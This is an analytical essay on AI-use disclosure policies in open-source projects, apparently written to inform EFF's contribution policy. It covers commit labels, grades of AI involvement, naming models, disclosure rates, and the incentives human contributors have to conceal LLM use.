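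Other projects want a label at the end of the commit message. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, has contributors use this form:

```
Assisted-by: Claude Code:claude-sonnet-4-6
```

The label stays in the project's history and goes wherever the code is copied, while a pull request description may remain only on GitHub. Having the label would help if a court ruled on generated code in five years, or if a model turned out to have reproduced somebody's work. The maintainers of FreeCAD, a design program, and Nextcloud, a file-sharing system, ask for both a label and a note in the description. The labels are not standardised, and Apache Kafka's maintainers suggest "Co-Authored-By" as one option, while RustPython's maintainers forbid it.

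A few projects grade the AI's involvement. Contributors to Kornia, a computer vision library, choose between human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated, and the maintainers promise not to punish anyone for confusing the last two. PicoClaw also has three grades, but its lowest covers both contributors who took suggestions from AI and those who used no AI, so it would hide the debugging conversation. The developers of SHAP, a tool for explaining models' predictions, instruct Claude to record its own part as "autonomous", "assisted" or "advised". That saves contributors from remembering, but only if they use Claude.

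Grades such as "AI-assisted" work badly for mixed contributions. If a person wrote the fix and a model wrote the test, the grade is accurate but doesn't show which part the model wrote. A required disclosure sentence in EFF's pull request descriptions would cover all four cases in the table, and a checkbox could remind people to write it.

### Should the disclosure name the model?

Of the 122 disclosure requests in the policies, 56 are for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the agent's name, 16 for the extent of its use and 9 for the model version. Hora and colleagues report that the Linux kernel's developers recently dropped their requirement to name the model in commit messages, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies".

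The objection is stronger than it may look, because programmers all over the world read the kernel's history, which is public and permanent. A company whose product appears in thousands of kernel commits gets an endorsement the developers never meant to give. Free software developers have another reason to mind, since the companies they would be advertising mostly keep their models closed.

If contributors name the model they used, and that model often makes a particular mistake, maintainers could search the history for its name and check those commits. But "Claude" alone wouldn't be enough, because the mistake may affect only one version, and few projects ask for the version. Contributors also switch between models during a single task.

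EFF has accused AI companies of putting profits before people, so it would have good reason to side with the kernel's developers. EFF could ask for a neutral label such as "LLM-assisted" in the commit and let contributors name the model in the pull request if a reviewer wants to know.

### How often contributors disclose

In pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop, Raskin and colleagues found that 13.9% of authors disclosed AI use at the start and another 1.6% did so only after a maintainer asked. The share barely changed when the researchers excluded the two projects that dominated the collection.

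The figure shows that maintainers who dealt with bad submissions seldom got any warning from the contributor. It does not show that six in seven contributors hide their use of AI. Maintainers had picked out these pull requests as slop, so careful work with an honest disclosure is mostly missing, and some of the contributors may have used no AI at all. Maintainers also flagged some pull requests because the contributor had broken a disclosure rule, which lowers the rate, while an open admission may have made others easier to label, which raises it.

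Searches for voluntary disclosures of AI use find few. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports 1,292, in 156 of more than 250,000 repositories. The study predates much of the growth in coding agents, and it can't count people who used AI without mentioning it.

More recent disclosures may be largely due to software defaults. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, searched GitHub for commits that mentioned AI tools and sorted 14,300 of them by wording. Of those that mentioned Claude, 80.5% explicitly credited it with the work, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Kraishan attributes this to different cultures among the tools' users. A simpler explanation is that some agents sign their commits by default. A contributor who never noticed the signature has disclosed AI use by accident, and EFF seems to want more than that when it asks contributors to "explicitly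 disclose" it.

A written policy might increase disclosure. *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, 2026) examined 385 AI policies and their effects on projects. According to a summary by Hora and colleagues, it found more disclosure, more engagement by maintainers and richer discussion during review. The summary gives no figures and doesn't mention a comparison with similar projects that had no policy.

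That comparison matters because disclosure was rising anyway. In Kraishan's sample, the share of AI-related commits with explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40% in late 2025, so a project that adopted a policy during those months would probably have seen more disclosure without one. Projects may also write a policy just when their maintainers have become worried about AI and started asking more questions, which would itself enrich the discussion. The result therefore supports the claim that disclosure increased after projects adopted policies, but not that the policies caused the whole increase.

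### The incentive to conceal

Suppose a contributor has an LLM-generated patch and cares only about getting it accepted. The figures below are invented. In both versions, a reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing concealed AI use and, if so, always rejects the patch.

| Invented figures | Disclosure costs a lot | Disclosure costs little |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance with disclosure | 40% | 57% |
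| Chance of acceptance if concealed and unnoticed | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the reviewer notices | 10% | 10% |
| Overall chance of acceptance if concealed | 54% | 54% |
| Choice with the better chance | Conceal | Disclose |

The 54% is 60% multiplied by the 90% chance of going unnoticed. If disclosure lowers the chance of acceptance from 60% to 40%, reviewers would have to catch more than a third of concealed cases for disclosure to be the better choice. If it lowers the chance only to 57%, they need to catch just over 5%. Because generated code is so hard to identify, a project can encourage disclosure more by reducing its effect on acceptance than by trying to catch people who conceal their use of an LLM.

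Contributors who plan to stay have more reason to disclose. If this one expects to have five more patches accepted, and the maintainers would ban them for concealing LLM use, a 10% risk of being caught means they lose half a patch on average. Concealment raises their chance of acceptance by only 14 percentage points, even where disclosure is a serious disadvantage, so they should disclose. Someone who will never return doesn't have this reason, so EFF is least likely to get an honest answer from the contributors it knows least about.

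EFF's present policy puts contributors who disclose LLM use at a disadvantage. It gives generated code lower priority than code that people wrote, and the contributor's own statement is often the only way to tell whether code was generated. ToS;DR's maintainers, by contrast, write that their requirement is "not intended to shame or penalize contributors". EFF can't simply copy them, because it wants its review time to help people learn. It could still give lower priority to code that contributors can't explain, which reviewers can find out by asking.

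The maintainers of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, promise not to penalize contributors for using AI but reject pull requests on "suspicion of undisclosed AI usage", as Hora and colleagues quote. This rightly gives contributors a reason to disclose, but suspicion is often wrong, and a contributor who wrote every line by hand has nothing to disclose and no way to prove that they didn't use AI.

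Some well-meant advice also makes it easier to conceal the use of an LLM. Brethorst (2025), writing for the Open Transit Software Foundation, tells contributors who use AI to remove redundant comments and "Make it look like code you actually wrote". The maintainers may also close anything that looks generated. Following this advice makes code easier to read, but it also removes clues that might have led a reviewer to ask whether the contributor used an LLM.

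There is little evidence that reviewers judge disclosed work more harshly. Bevy's maintainers felt that their old ban had punished people for disclosing, but they didn't say how many. Kraishan compared 311 pull requests that explicitly credited an AI tool with 2,897 that only mentioned one. Those with explicit credit received 21% more comments, and 38% of their comments contained a question, compared with 31% for the other group. Both effects were small, and the tone was close to neutral in both groups.

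The comparison group is a problem because it includes commits with messages such as "Adding Copilot support", which describe a feature and may contain no generated code. So Kraishan did not compare people who disclosed AI use with people who concealed it. An extra question is also not harsh treatment, since a reviewer who asks what the model wrote is using the disclosure as EFF intends. Pull requests that mentioned Claude, the tool with by far the most explicit credit, drew proportionally fewer questions than those that mentioned Copilot. An experiment could settle whether disclosure leads to harsher reviews by showing reviewers the same patches with and without one.

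### What reviewers gain when only some people disclose

EFF wants disclosure so that it can spend its time wisely, which doesn't require full compliance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project receives 60 changes in a month, that models wrote 30 of them, and that contributors disclose half of those. The reviewer now knows which 15 changes have been disclosed as generated. Another 15 of the remaining 45 are also generated, so the chance that a change without a notice is generated has fallen only from one in two to one in three.

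When a contributor discloses using an LLM, EFF's reviewers can check whether the contributor replaced the model's comments, look for edits to unrelated files, and ask what the tests leave out. They would be wrong to treat the other 45 changes as handwritten and read them less carefully.

A more serious objection is that people who disclose may be the more conscientious contributors. Reviewers would then give the extra scrutiny to the better generated work and only an ordinary review to the rest. The low disclosure rate among slop pull requests is consistent with this, but confirming it would require knowing the rate among good generated ones.

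The objection applies mainly to a bare "yes", which gives reviewers a reason to be suspicious but no indication of what to check. A fuller disclosure can save them time. If a contributor writes, "The model wrote the retry loop, and I haven't tried it on Windows," the reviewer knows which lines to read closely and which test to run, even if other contributors leave out such details.
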